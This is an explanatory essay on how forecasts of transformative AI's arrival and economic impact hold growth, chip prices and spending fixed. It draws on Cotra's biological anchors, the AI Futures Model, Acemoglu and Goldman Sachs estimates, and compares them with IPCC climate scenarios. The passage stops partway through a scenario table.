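# AI forecasts that hold the economy fixed, and what climate scenarios can teach them

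## What does it mean for an AI forecast to hold the economy fixed?

To estimate when developers will be able to afford some future AI system, or what that system will do to wages, a forecaster has to say how fast output will grow, what computer chips will cost and how many workers employers will want. Many forecasters take these numbers from an ordinary economic projection, of the kind a finance ministry might make without considering AI. That would be fine for most technologies. A forecast of electric-toothbrush sales can use a national growth rate because toothbrushes won't change that rate.

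A forecast that holds the economy fixed leaves out changes that AI itself may well cause. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, circulated a well-known draft estimate of when "transformative AI" would become affordable to build. She defined the term as AI that makes the economy grow about ten times faster than it does today, or roughly 30% a year. To estimate what developers could afford, she capped spending on a training run at 1% of the GDP (yearly output) of the largest economy, and assumed that this GDP would grow 3% a year until 2100. Her growth assumption therefore stays at 3% even after the date when she forecasts that transformative AI will be affordable.

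A forecast of transformative AI can in principle assume 3% growth without contradicting itself. Growth could stay at 3% until the AI arrives and jump afterwards, and the forecast only has to cover the years before. But Cotra has written that she expects growth to reach about 10% a year at some point before it reaches 30%. If so, 3% is too low for the last years before transformative AI, when developers have to find the money for the decisive training run.

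### What counts as transformative

The idea of transformative AI goes back to Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, who in 2016 described AI that would bring about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) collects this and several later definitions, and objects that it is far from clear what a change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would involve. Cotra has a numerical answer, which she explained to the interviewer Daniel Filan in 2021. The economy now doubles about every 25 years, and transformative AI would make it double every two and a half. Annual growth would rise from 2.8% to 32%, or roughly from 3% to 30%.

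The analogy compares growth rates by their ratio. World growth rose from about 0.1% a year before 1700 to about 1% after 1850, a tenfold increase that added less than one percentage point. Another tenfold increase, from today's rate of about 3% to 30%, would add 27 points, and it is fair to doubt how much we can infer about it from the first. Tenfold is a high bar, and Open Philanthropy notes that people who talk of a "4th industrial revolution" typically have a much smaller change in mind.

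The tenfold rise in Cotra's definition also assumes that people use the software wherever it would be profitable, a condition quoted in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. Transformative AI could therefore exist while regulation or slow adoption kept measured growth near 3%. Some definitions leave out growth altogether. Allan Dafoe's 2018 definition refers to "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power", and in 2019 Gruetzemacher and colleagues required AI that replaces humans in at least half of economically useful work. A 3% baseline does not formally contradict either definition, though it is hard to imagine AI taking over half of all work with no effect on growth.

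### Inputs, baselines and feedback

An input is *exogenous* when the modeller sets it and the model's results cannot change it. A quantity is *endogenous* when the model calculates it, so it changes with the other results. The *baseline* is the path of growth, prices, employment or policy that a forecast takes as given. In Cotra's model, 3% growth is an exogenous baseline and the date of transformative AI is endogenous.

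Economists who study the effects of AI often take AI progress as given instead. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), in a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, start from a path of AI capabilities and calculate GDP, wages and unemployment. In their modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030. In their extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and growth reaches 15%. In Cotra's model growth pays for AI, and in this one AI raises growth. Together these effects form a loop, but each model calculates one half of it and takes the other half as given.

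A *feedback* is an effect of AI that changes the inputs the forecaster used to predict AI's progress. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* describes one in which more ideas lead to more output, more output to more AI systems, and more AI systems to more ideas. A toy example with invented numbers shows how quickly the importance of a feedback changes with its strength.

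Suppose a country would produce 100 without AI, and that for every 100 it produces it can afford enough AI to add 20. A forecaster who holds the baseline fixed gets 100 + 20 = 120. But a country producing 120 can afford more AI, which adds 24 where the forecaster had 20, and then a country producing 124 can afford a little more again. The sum 100 + 20 + 4 + 0.8 + … settles at 125. In general, if AI adds a fraction *a* of output, then

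Y = 100 + aY, so Y = 100 / (1 − a).

When *a* is 0.2, the fixed-baseline answer is 120 and the full answer is 125, a small difference. When *a* is 0.6, the answers are 160 and 250. When *a* is 1, the sum grows without limit. This is a crude version of the runaway growth that some economic models produce, since it leaves out time, among other things.

Some simulations suggest the loop could be strong before AI is transformative in Cotra's sense. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes runs of GATE, the group's model of AI automation, in which growth may pass 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of economically useful tasks. Growth passes 30% when the share is closer to 50–70%. These runs use default settings, and nobody has observed such an economy. If a real economy behaved similarly, growth would be far above 3% in the years before the threshold.

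### Why the error can go either way

It is tempting to conclude that a fixed baseline always makes AI look further off than it is, since a richer economy can pay for more chips. But chips have a price, and the price can move too:

chips bought = share of GDP spent × GDP ÷ price per chip

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a chip costs $30,000, so 1% of a $30 trillion economy buys 10 million chips. If AI raises GDP by half, to $45 trillion, and the extra demand pushes the chip price up to $36,000, the same 1% buys 12.5 million chips. A forecaster who held GDP and the chip price fixed would then have expected AI too late. If the price instead doubles to $60,000, 1% of GDP buys only 7.5 million chips, and that forecaster would have expected AI too early.

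The price of chips would rise faster than the developer's budget only if other buyers bid it up. The developer's own spending would not do this, because a buyer with more money normally ends up with at least as many chips as before. But if thousands of firms want chips to *run* AI on their office work, they bid against the developer, who wants chips to *train* the next system. AI's commercial success then makes the next system more expensive to train.

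In economics, a *partial equilibrium* analysis looks at one market, such as chips, and holds incomes and all other prices fixed. A *general equilibrium* analysis solves for every price and income together. For example, if a car engine burns 20% less fuel per mile and the owner drives as much as before, it saves 20% of the fuel. But driving is now cheaper, and if the owner drives 10% more, the saving falls to 12% (0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88). That is the partial equilibrium answer, because it holds the price of fuel fixed. If everyone buys such a car, fuel gets cheaper and people have money left over for other things that burn fuel, so the general equilibrium saving may be smaller still. Energy researchers call this loss of savings the rebound effect.

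How much an omission like this matters depends on its size relative to the other uncertainties, which forecasters usually measure in *orders of magnitude*, or factors of ten. The gap between 12.5 and 7.5 million chips is about a fifth of an order of magnitude. Cotra's estimate of the computation that transformative AI would need spans about 22 orders of magnitude, so a single error of this kind would be negligible by comparison. But the effect compounds over time. Ten years of growth at 30% instead of 3% leaves an economy about ten times larger, which would raise a spending cap as much as letting developers spend 10% of GDP instead of 1%.

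### Projections, predictions and the word "if"

Climate research is a natural comparison because economic activity produces emissions, and the resulting climate change affects economic activity. Climate researchers have spent decades deciding which parts of that loop to hold fixed. They have documented many of their decisions, for instance in the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, five standard accounts of how societies might develop.

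The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Its *Annex I Glossary* defines a *scenario* as a plausible description of the future based on an internally consistent set of assumptions, and adds that scenarios are "neither predictions nor forecasts". A *projection* is what a model calculates from such assumptions. The IPCC distinguishes it from a *prediction* because the assumptions may never come true. For example, "If growth is 3% a year, the economy will be 81% larger in 20 years" is a projection, and it stays correct even if growth turns out to be 1%. Without the first clause, it would be a prediction, and growth of 1% would make it wrong.

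A *conditional forecast* gives the chance of something if stated assumptions hold, and an *unconditional forecast* averages over all the ways the assumptions might turn out. Say a forecaster puts the chance of transformative AI by 2045 at 30% if growth stays at 3%, and at 50% if early AI lifts growth to 8%. If she gives the first case a 75% chance and the second 25%, ignoring all others, her unconditional forecast is 0.75 × 30% + 0.25 × 50% = 35%. She could correctly publish the 30% as a forecast that assumes 3% growth, but headlines tend to leave out that assumption.

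Twenty years of 3% growth would be a sign that AI had not amounted to much, so someone who learned that growth had stayed at 3% ought to lower their estimate of AI progress. Typing 3% into a spreadsheet, by contrast, fixes growth without changing the forecast of AI progress.

Conditions within a single forecast can also conflict. Cotra told Filan that her spending figures, which eventually reach most of a trillion dollars, apply when people believe they have a good shot at "some crazy AI system". Investors willing to spend that much on a training run have presumably already seen AI earn a great deal, and an economy in which AI earns that much is probably no longer on its old growth path.

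One remedy is to calculate both halves of the loop at once. An *integrated assessment model* joins a physical or technical system to the economy in one calculation. The IPCC describes one class of these models with detailed energy, land use and industry and a simplified climate, and another class that also counts the costs of climate impacts but has a cruder economy. Models in the first class leave part of the loop open because they omit the harm that warming does. GATE, the Epoch AI model, applies the integrated assessment design to AI.

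### Three ways to leave an effect out

Three forecasters of transformative AI could all use 3% growth and mean quite different things by it.

One forecaster may be *assuming no effect*, meaning she believes that AI will not change growth before the date in question. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* argues that AI could take over before GDP accelerates. In a reply to *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future*, a commenter expects something similar if advanced AI is only about four years away. Developers would use their AI systems for AI research, algorithms would improve faster and faster, and most of the economy would still be unautomated at the point of no return. If that is right, an ordinary GDP path is the correct input. But a forecaster who accepted this argument could hardly hold algorithmic progress at its old pace, because the argument depends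 on AI greatly speeding up research.

Another forecaster may be making a *declared omission*. He thinks AI will affect growth, but leaves the effect out for a reason and says so. Climate researchers do this routinely. The IPCC (2014) calls its baseline scenarios "counterfactual constructions". They show what emissions would be without further policy, so that researchers can compare policies against them. Other reference scenarios leave out the impacts of climate change itself, also to provide a comparison. Researchers can use such a scenario without believing it will happen, so it would be a misreading to mark it wrong when it doesn't.

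The remaining case is the *silent omission*, where the 3% appears in a cell without explanation. A reader cannot tell whether the forecaster weighed AI's effect and found it small, set it aside on purpose, or never thought about it. If growth turns out to be 6% because of AI, the forecaster who assumed no effect was mistaken and the one who declared the omission was not, but we still cannot tell whether the silent forecaster was mistaken.

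Real forecasts often fall somewhere between these. When Cotra posted her *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that her estimates were "very much in flux" and that she had not pinned down many of the inputs. That warning was honest, but it applied equally to every number and didn't indicate which way any of them might be off. She was more specific when asked about spending in the interview with Filan the following year, saying that a fuller version would look at the revenue that the machine-learning industry feeds back to its investors. Readers can use this to adjust the forecast, since more revenue means more money for training runs and so, if chip prices hold, an earlier date.

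## Where do forecasts of AI's arrival assume a fixed economy?

Cotra's 3% growth rate is one cell in a spreadsheet. Other cells describe the economy too, including the price of computation and the share of national output that a developer would spend, and AI could change any of them. In 2022 she moved her median date from 2050 to 2040, and Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that her premises held up well but her date was about twenty years too late. Her calculation is still worth rebuilding because later forecasters borrowed its structure and it is simple enough to show how much each fixed number matters.

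### Cotra's calculation

Cotra asked in which year a developer could afford the computation needed to train a "transformative model", a single AI system whose copies would together amount to transformative AI. Training adjusts a neural network's parameters (its internal numbers) to fit data, and she measured the computation it takes in FLOP, a count of arithmetic operations. She had to estimate how many FLOP training would take with 2020 algorithms, and how many a developer could afford in each later year.

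For the training requirement, Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, multiplied three quantities:

training FLOP = F × H × KP^α

F is the number of FLOP the model performs per "subjective second", the time it needs to process as much as a person takes in during one second. Cotra put F at about 10¹⁶, ten times her central estimate for the human brain. H is the horizon length, roughly the number of subjective seconds that must pass before anyone can tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. It might be a few minutes at most for a customer-service bot, but years for abilities that natural selection shaped over whole generations. Cotra described H as her biggest source of uncertainty. The last term is the number of stretches of length H that training requires, which rises with P, the number of parameters.

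She used the formula for four of her six "biological anchors", and for the other two she counted the computation that nature had done. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* gives the medians below. The weights are Cotra's best guesses. (Epoch AI's summary has the weights for the short and long horizons the other way round.)

| Anchor | Basis | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One human brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
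| Short horizon | Brain-scale network, H from 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-scale network with one parameter per byte of the human genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | H from 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | H from 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is too low. Cotra also published a blank template that weights the anchors equally, so anyone who copies numbers from it will get a different curve.

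Nothing in this half of the calculation depends on the economy. The other half is about *effective compute*, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it:

effective compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

As *Transformative AI and Compute* explains, Cotra modelled each factor as a curve that grows exponentially and then levels off.

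Cotra assumed that a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025 and that the price of computation would then halve every 2.5 years, levelling off after falling by about six orders of magnitude. To support this, she listed gains that she thought chipmakers could achieve in twenty years, which multiply to 144: a factor of 3 from more efficient transistors, 6 from designing chips for AI, and three separate factors of 2 as designs stabilised and the industry spread its costs. The forecast price does not depend on how many chips buyers want. Cotra considered these price forecasts the least robust numbers in her report.

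For algorithmic progress, she started from a study by the OpenAI researchers Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that the computation needed to match an older image classifier had halved every 13 to 16 months. She assumed a slower halving time of 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor, reasoning that researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark but not on a transformative model nobody has built. She also capped total progress at one to five orders of magnitude. None of these inputs makes research go faster as AI gets better at doing it.

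GDP enters the forecast through spending. *Willingness to spend* is the most developers would pay for one training run, and Cotra started it at $1 billion in 2025. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* sets out Cotra's reasoning for later years. The relevant companies held $50–100 billion in cash, had market values about ten times as large, and could perhaps borrow up to half of their market value. Their share of the economy would grow if AI kept improving. So by 2040 one of them might spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a transformative project, including perhaps $100 billion on the final training run.

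A hundredfold rise over 15 years is a doubling every 2.3 years. Cotra's text and template use 2 years, while Hadshar lists Cotra's input as 2.5. Cotra also adds some economic feedback here by hand, since she expects AI companies to become a larger part of the economy, but she doesn't let the economy grow larger as a result.

Eventually spending reaches the 1% cap. Cotra's precedents for the cap are the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, which at their height took around 0.5% of US output for about four years, and she thought AI would be more valuable than either. The 3% growth rate is in line with US growth over recent decades. She considered using a share of world output, but she felt there would be less cooperation worldwide than within one nation, and national projects gave her more precedents. She also thought a fuller projection could start from the surplus a transformative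 model would create, which would tie spending to the value of AI. The 1% cap instead ties it to the size of an economy that AI hasn't changed.

### What the 3% does to the answer

US GDP was about $21 trillion in 2020, so 1% of it was $210 billion. With spending doubling every two years, the two paths in year *t* are

spending = $1 billion × 2^((t − 2025)/2)

cap = $210 billion × 1.03^(t − 2020)

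Spending reaches the cap in 2042, at about $406 billion. (Cotra's own curve bends before the cap, but a sharp corner makes the arithmetic easier.) Until then, the economy's growth rate makes no difference to spending, unless it is low enough for spending to reach the cap earlier. After 2042, spending grows with the economy at 3% a year and reaches $510 billion in 2050, enough to buy 2 × 10³² FLOP. If algorithms are 1,000 times more efficient by then, this is equivalent to 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP in 2020. That is enough for the median of the medium-horizon anchor but not of the long-horizon one.

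If growth jumped to 10% in 2042 and stayed there, spending in 2050 would be $844 billion instead of $510 billion, or 66% more. But effective compute is already nearly doubling every year. Falling prices contribute 0.4 doublings a year, better algorithms contribute 0.5 (if the required compute halves every two years), and 3% growth contributes 0.04. The extra money equals about 0.7 of a doubling, so the compute expected in 2050 would arrive about eight months sooner. Cotra's probability climbs from roughly 8% in 2030 to 46% in 2050, a little under two points a year, so eight months adds about one percentage point.

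Other changes to the same example give larger shifts:

| Change | Compute expected in 2050 arrives earlier by |
|---|---|
| GDP grows 10% a year from 2042 | 8 months |
| GDP grows 10% a year from 2030 | 1 year 10 months |
| GDP grows 30% a year from 2042 | 2 years |
| The cap is 10% of GDP instead of 1% | 2 years 6 months |
| Algorithms improve twice as fast from 2042 | 2 years 8 months |

Holding Cotra's growth rate fixed makes fairly little difference unless the boom starts early or is enormous. On a logarithmic scale, a few years of 10% growth instead of 3% matters little compared with the other changes in the forecast. The changes in the last two rows matter more, and neither depends on a boom. Investors impressed by AI revenue could put a larger share of GDP into AI even if the economy grows at its ordinary rate, and AI systems that write code and run experiments could speed up research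 while GDP statistics still look normal. A tenfold speed-up of algorithmic research from 2042 would bring the date forward by more than six years.

All these figures let algorithms improve without limit. If improvement were capped at a factor of 1,000, well inside Cotra's range, algorithms would reach the cap around 2045 even at the ordinary pace, and faster research would not bring the 2050 level any closer. Growth of 10% from 2042 would then bring that level 16 months closer, since less else would be changing. How much AI-accelerated research can matter in her framework therefore depends on a ceiling in the part of the model she had researched least.

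Real forecasters have produced a much bigger disagreement about spending than any of these. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters" (people with strong records in forecasting contests) answered questions that overlap with Cotra's inputs. The median superforecaster expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost $35 million. The median forecasts out to 2050 implied that spending would double only every 8.4 years and that the price of computation would halve every 4.1 years.

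Hadshar put these numbers into Cotra's model, and the probability of affordable transformative compute by 2050 fell from about 46% to 20%. The median date moved from 2050 to around 2090. The doubling time of spending accounted for more of the gap than any other input. The tournament had no questions about the spending cap or GDP growth, so Hadshar kept Cotra's values for both. With spending doubling this slowly, the largest run costs only about $17 billion in 2100. Spending never gets near the cap of 1% of GDP, so almost any GDP growth rate would give the same result.

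Some forecasters in the tournament also raised the missing feedback, noting that AI's effect on the economy might raise the spending ceiling arbitrarily high. This argument doesn't seem to have moved the median much. When asked directly, the superforecasters gave only a 3.75% chance of transformative AI by 2070, defined as a year of world growth above 15%, while the model gives about 35% with their inputs. The 35% is conditional on Cotra's framework, which Hadshar warns they probably wouldn't accept.

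Epoch AI's later *Direct Approach Interactive Model* has a similar structure. The user sets the growth of investment, the price of hardware, the pace of algorithmic progress and the compute requirement. The assumptions are easy to see and change, but investment still doesn't respond to what the AI turns out to be worth. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* repeated the tournament comparison with this model, and yearly growth in spending was again the largest source of disagreement.

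The estimates also change a lot if spending jumps straight to the cap. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* assumes that a US government project spends the same share of GDP as the Manhattan or Apollo projects did at their peak, and estimates that this would make a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP possible by the end of 2027. That is more than a hundred times what Cotra's template allows for that year. Part of the difference comes from the price of computation, and Cotra cut her own estimate of that price about tenfold in her 2022 update. Much of the rest arises because the project doesn't have to wait until 2042 for the money.

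### The AI Futures Model: research responds, money doesn't

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of the next few years. Eli Lifland, who worked on it, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that part of the motivation was a lack of good scenarios that play events all the way through. In December 2025 the group replaced the quantitative models behind the scenario with the AI Futures Model, which calculates one of the feedbacks that Cotra left out.

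The new model starts from the *time horizon* of AI systems instead of the brain. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures this as the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes with a given reliability, usually 50% or 80%. The forecasters extrapolate the time horizon against effective compute until it reaches a level at which they judge that an AI could replace a developer's entire coding staff. They call such a system an Automated Coder. The next stage is the automation of "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from them. After that, AI systems improve AI software without human researchers.

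The feedback happens within the developer's own research. Better AI does more of the coding and chooses more of the experiments, so software improves faster, which raises effective compute and makes the AI better again. Tom Davidson's earlier takeoff model also feeds automation back into research. Ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, and the computing power available for experiments limits how much the extra labour can achieve. With Lifland's median parameters, each doubling of the research speed-up would take about 20% longer than the last if only research taste were improving, but in 38% of simulations successive doublings get faster.

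Two important inputs, the leading developer's compute and its number of employees each year, follow paths fixed in advance. The forecasters expect both to grow more slowly later on, as companies run into limits on chips, energy, investment and recruitment. In a simulation, the developer gets no extra chips however useful its AI becomes.

The group's account of why its forecast changed gives a rough idea of how much such a path matters. On its faster setting, the model behind *AI 2027* had a "superhuman coder", a more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder, arriving in January 2027. The new model with median parameters gives December 2031, about five years later. Slower growth in the compute and staffing paths accounts for about one of those years. A weaker effect from early research automation accounts for about two, partly because the old model left out diminishing returns to software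 research and partly because the new one expects less help from AI systems less capable than a superhuman coder. Treating experiment compute as a separate bottleneck added another year, and other parameter changes make up the rest. How the forecasters modelled the feedback thus mattered more than the fixed paths did, which fits the Cotra example.

The forecasters acknowledge that their model leaves out AI's effects on hardware research, chip production and the wider economy, and they say in which direction this biases the results. These effects take longer to arrive than software gains, but Lifland thinks a year might be enough for them to make a substantial difference. Mainly for this reason, he raised his probability of getting from an Automated Coder to superintelligence within three years from the model's 43% to 60%. He raised the one-year figure only from 26% to 30%. He made these adjustments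 by judgement, not calculation.

He instead moved the date of the Automated Coder itself later, from late 2030 in the model to mid-2032, because the model might contain mistakes and training data might run short. A reader who assumed that a fixed compute path makes a forecast too late would have moved the date earlier.

The group also gives some weight to a much cruder method, which extrapolates AI revenue until it makes up most of the world economy. Leading AI companies were taking in around $20 billion a year in late 2025, and revenue was growing about 4.1-fold annually. If that continued, revenue would reach $100 trillion, most of today's world output, around the end of 2031. This calculation holds world output fixed. If AI had doubled world output by then, AI revenue would need to double once more to reach the same share, which would take about six months at that pace. A bigger weakness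 is the assumption that revenue keeps quadrupling every year for six years, and the forecasters acknowledge that every earlier fast-growing technology sector levelled off.

### What happens to the trend if compute slows down

METR's time horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019, while developers' compute also grew exponentially. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, asked what would happen to the first trend if the second weakened. They have a time horizon that depends on A × C, where C is training compute and A is the efficiency of algorithms. Algorithms improve according to a standard equation from growth economics:

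dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

E is the compute used for experiments, λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Once growth is steady, A grows λ/β times as fast as E. If training and experiment compute both grow at rate *g*, effective compute grows at (1 + λ/β)*g*, and the time horizon grows at a constant multiple of that. With the quoted values, the horizon grows about 0.9 times as fast as compute. If compute growth halves, the horizon's growth also halves, so a doubling time of seven months becomes fourteen.

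Whitfill and colleagues projected compute from OpenAI's projections of its spending up to 2030, as reported in the press, and held growth at the 2029–30 rate after that. They converted dollars to FLOP by assuming that hardware would keep improving at its 2018–2025 pace. On this path, compute growth slows from about 2028, and AI that can do month-long tasks at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029 as on the simple trend. The delay is seven years at 80% reliability, which lags behind 50%, so more of the remaining progress falls in the years when compute grows more slowly.

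They tested one step in the argument on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families. Models within each family used similar algorithms but different amounts of compute. Time horizon rose with compute along roughly the same straight line on a logarithmic plot, and a single slope explained about 91% of the variation within models and benchmarks. However, the line flattened somewhat at the top, and they don't consider evidence from two families decisive.

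The result assumes, as Whitfill and colleagues state in the abstract, that there is no software-only singularity, meaning a runaway improvement in AI driven by better software without more hardware. The equation for algorithms has no term for labour, human or artificial, so in the equation extra AI researchers add nothing without more experiment compute. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human staff to the equation and find that halving compute growth would still cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45%. That check uses the growth of OpenAI's workforce, about 1.6-fold a year, and leaves out AI workers, whose numbers and skill could grow far faster. The omission of AI labour is the main difference from the AI Futures Model, in which AI labour speeds up research even though experiment compute holds it back.

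The forecast's spending path already depends partly on a guess about AI progress, because OpenAI presumably based its spending plans on the revenue it expected from better models. If month-long tasks were delayed by four to seven years, that revenue might not come, and compute could slow even more. But if AI at the level expected for 2030 proved very profitable, there would be little reason to expect spending growth to stay at its 2029–30 rate. The forecast also assumes that chip prices keep falling on trend, which a rush to run AI across the economy could prevent.

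### What each forecast holds fixed

In the table, "too late" means that the forecast would probably give an earlier date for AI's arrival if it included AI's effects on the economy and on research.

| Forecast | What it holds fixed | Stated? | Likely direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | 3% GDP growth, spending cap of 1% of GDP, falling compute prices, pace of algorithmic progress | Inputs stated; AI's effect on them not estimated | Too late, mainly through spending share and research speed; too early if demand pushes up chip prices |
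| Cotra's model with superforecasters' inputs, run by Hadshar | The same, with much slower growth in spending | Yes, with a warning that the forecasters may reject the model | Too late if AI revenue attracts investment; GDP growth has almost no effect |
| Epoch AI, Direct Approach | Investment, hardware prices and algorithmic progress, as set by the user | Yes, as adjustable inputs | Too late if AI speeds up investment or research |
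| Extrapolation of AI revenue | Size of the world economy, growth rate of revenue | Growth rate stated; fixed economy implicit | Slightly too early from the fixed economy; far too early if revenue levels off |
| AI Futures Model, 2025 | Compute and staff of the leading developer; no AI effect on hardware or the wider economy | Yes, with the direction and a manual adjustment | Takeoff too slow; date of the Automated Coder less clear |
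| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | OpenAI's spending path, hardware price trend, no research contribution from AI labour | Yes, as an explicit condition | Too late if AI labour speeds up research; too early if weak revenue cuts spending |

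## What do forecasts of AI's economic impact hold fixed?

Cotra and the forecasters who followed her assume AI will improve for decades while the economy stays on its old path. Economists who forecast AI's effect on output and wages mostly do the reverse, working out how an economy would respond to AI that can do a fixed set of tasks. Even so, their estimates of AI's contribution to growth range from less than a tenth of a percentage point a year to nearly three points.

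### A productivity forecast in four numbers

An economist usually begins by dividing jobs into tasks, such as reviewing a contract or taking a patient's history. Researchers rate which tasks an AI system could do, or could help a worker do much faster, and call those tasks *exposed*. The rest is multiplication:

productivity gain = share of tasks AI takes on × labor cost saved on each × labor's share of total cost

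Productivity here means *total factor productivity* (TFP), or output for a given amount of labor and capital combined.

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, used this method to reach the best-known of the low estimates. In his 2024 draft, 20% of US tasks are exposed to AI, and firms can profitably automate 23% of those within ten years, which makes 4.6% of all tasks. AI saves 27% of the labor cost on each one. A labor share of about 0.57 then reproduces his total:

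0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.0071

Acemoglu expects AI to raise total factor productivity (TFP) by 0.71% over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. US TFP has grown by about 1% a year since the Second World War, so the ten-year gain equals between eight and nine months of growth at that rate.

Acemoglu can multiply shares by savings like this because of a theorem Charles Hulten published in 1978. If firms spend $2 out of every $100 of GDP on bookkeeping, and bookkeeping becomes 10% cheaper, the theorem implies that economy-wide productivity rises by 0.2%, which is the 2% share times the 10% saving. Some bookkeepers will change jobs and firms may buy more bookkeeping, but an economist can ignore these shifts when the change is small. If markets work well, the last dollar spent on bookkeeping is worth as much as the last dollar spent on anything else, so moving a few dollars or workers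 between them gains almost nothing. Acemoglu therefore doesn't need to know where the affected workers end up.

### What stays at today's values

Hulten's theorem is exact only for very small changes, because spending shares change when costs change. Say a company spends $10 of every $100 on translation and AI cuts the cost of translation by 90%. If the company wants no more translation than before, it now spends $1 on it, and another 90% cut would save only 90 cents. Using the old 10% share would count the second cut as another $9. If the company instead responds to the lower cost by translating everything it publishes, its spending might go up, and then the old share would be too low.

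The calculation also uses today's wages. If AI does a $40-an-hour task for 27% less, it costs the firm $29.20 an hour. But if the workers it replaced bid the wage down to $30, the firm would save only 80 cents an hour by using AI and might not use it.

These forecasts also use today's list of tasks, so they leave out any gains from new products or new kinds of work. Economists at the Penn Wharton Budget Model, who made a similar forecast in 2025, warn readers about this omission.

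Most importantly, the ratings describe AI as it was when they were made. Acemoglu takes his 20% from a 2023 study and applies it to a whole decade. In his forecast, firms adopt AI for some of the exposed tasks over those ten years, but AI never becomes able to do any of the other 80%.

*Contra Acemoglu on AI* similarly argues that Acemoglu offers an estimate of AI's whole macroeconomic effect but dismisses the most important channels, such as faster research, in a single sentence. If more fields of science came to rely on heavy computation, that alone might double productivity growth.

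### Goldman Sachs and the spread of estimates

In 2023 Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs used the same kind of task data and got a far larger estimate. They judged that AI could do 13 of the 39 types of work activity in a US database of occupations, up to difficulty 4 on a 7-point scale. They left out outdoor and physical work. Where AI could do at least half of a job's tasks, they assumed it would probably replace the worker. Where it could do between 10% and 49%, they assumed it would help the worker. They estimated that AI could do up to a quarter of current work and would raise US labor productivity (output per worker) by just under 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years.

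That comes to about 15% over the decade, roughly twenty times Acemoglu's 0.71%. A factor of five comes from assuming that AI takes over a quarter of work, rather than Acemoglu's 4.6%. Part of the remaining gap arises because the 15% measures output per worker, while Acemoglu's figure measures TFP. When TFP rises, firms usually invest more as well, so output per worker rises about 1.5 times as much as TFP, according to the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel.

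The two forecasts also cover different decades. Acemoglu's begins now, while Goldman's begins once businesses have widely adopted AI, which for earlier technologies took about twenty years from the breakthrough. Both could be right if AI has little effect until the mid-2030s and a boom follows. But Briggs and Kodnani also hold AI's abilities fixed, assuming it can do tasks up to difficulty 4 on a 7-point scale.

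*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects 14 forecasts published since 2023, along with the assumptions behind most of them. Twelve put AI's contribution to growth at between 0.07 and 2.8 percentage points a year. The other two put total growth at about 18% and 30% a year. They come from a 2024 study by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh and from Epoch AI's GATE model, and in both, AI eventually automates essentially all work. No forecast falls between the two groups, and the main difference between them is whether they assume AI keeps improving.

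Going by the assumptions Cunningham lists, most of the lower forecasts allow for little further progress in AI. The Penn Wharton forecast runs to 2075, when it has AI raising GDP by 3.7%, up from 1.5% in 2035. AI's yearly contribution to growth peaks in 2032, at 0.2 percentage points. The forecasters let the saving on each task grow from 25% to 40%, but they keep the set of jobs that AI can affect much the same, so little is left to gain once most firms have adopted it. An International Monetary Fund (IMF) team used the same method for Europe but stopped its forecast after five years because the method doesn't capture AI's longer-term effects.

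The low forecasts also agree partly because they share inputs. The IMF team used an exposure of 19.9%, an adoption rate of 23% and a saving of 27%, which are almost exactly Acemoglu's figures. A European Central Bank estimate uses his framework, and Penn Wharton uses the same 23%. Higher up the range, the Bank for International Settlements assumed that AI adds 1.5 points a year to productivity growth, citing Goldman Sachs among others, and calculated the effects on output and inflation. Agreement among these institutions is therefore weaker evidence than the same number of independent estimates would be.

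### Letting wages and returns to capital move

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) keeps the task method but lets wages and the return to capital respond. This paper, which has the modest and extreme scenarios, comes from the Anthropic Institute, and Anthropic has an interest in the subject because it develops the Claude models. In the paper's model, workers are either in cognitive occupations, about 62% of the total, or in other occupations, and AI affects only the cognitive tasks.

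All three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026. AI affects 14% of the economy's tasks, and people use it for about a tenth of the work in those tasks, or 1.4% of all work. The scenarios then diverge:

| By 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
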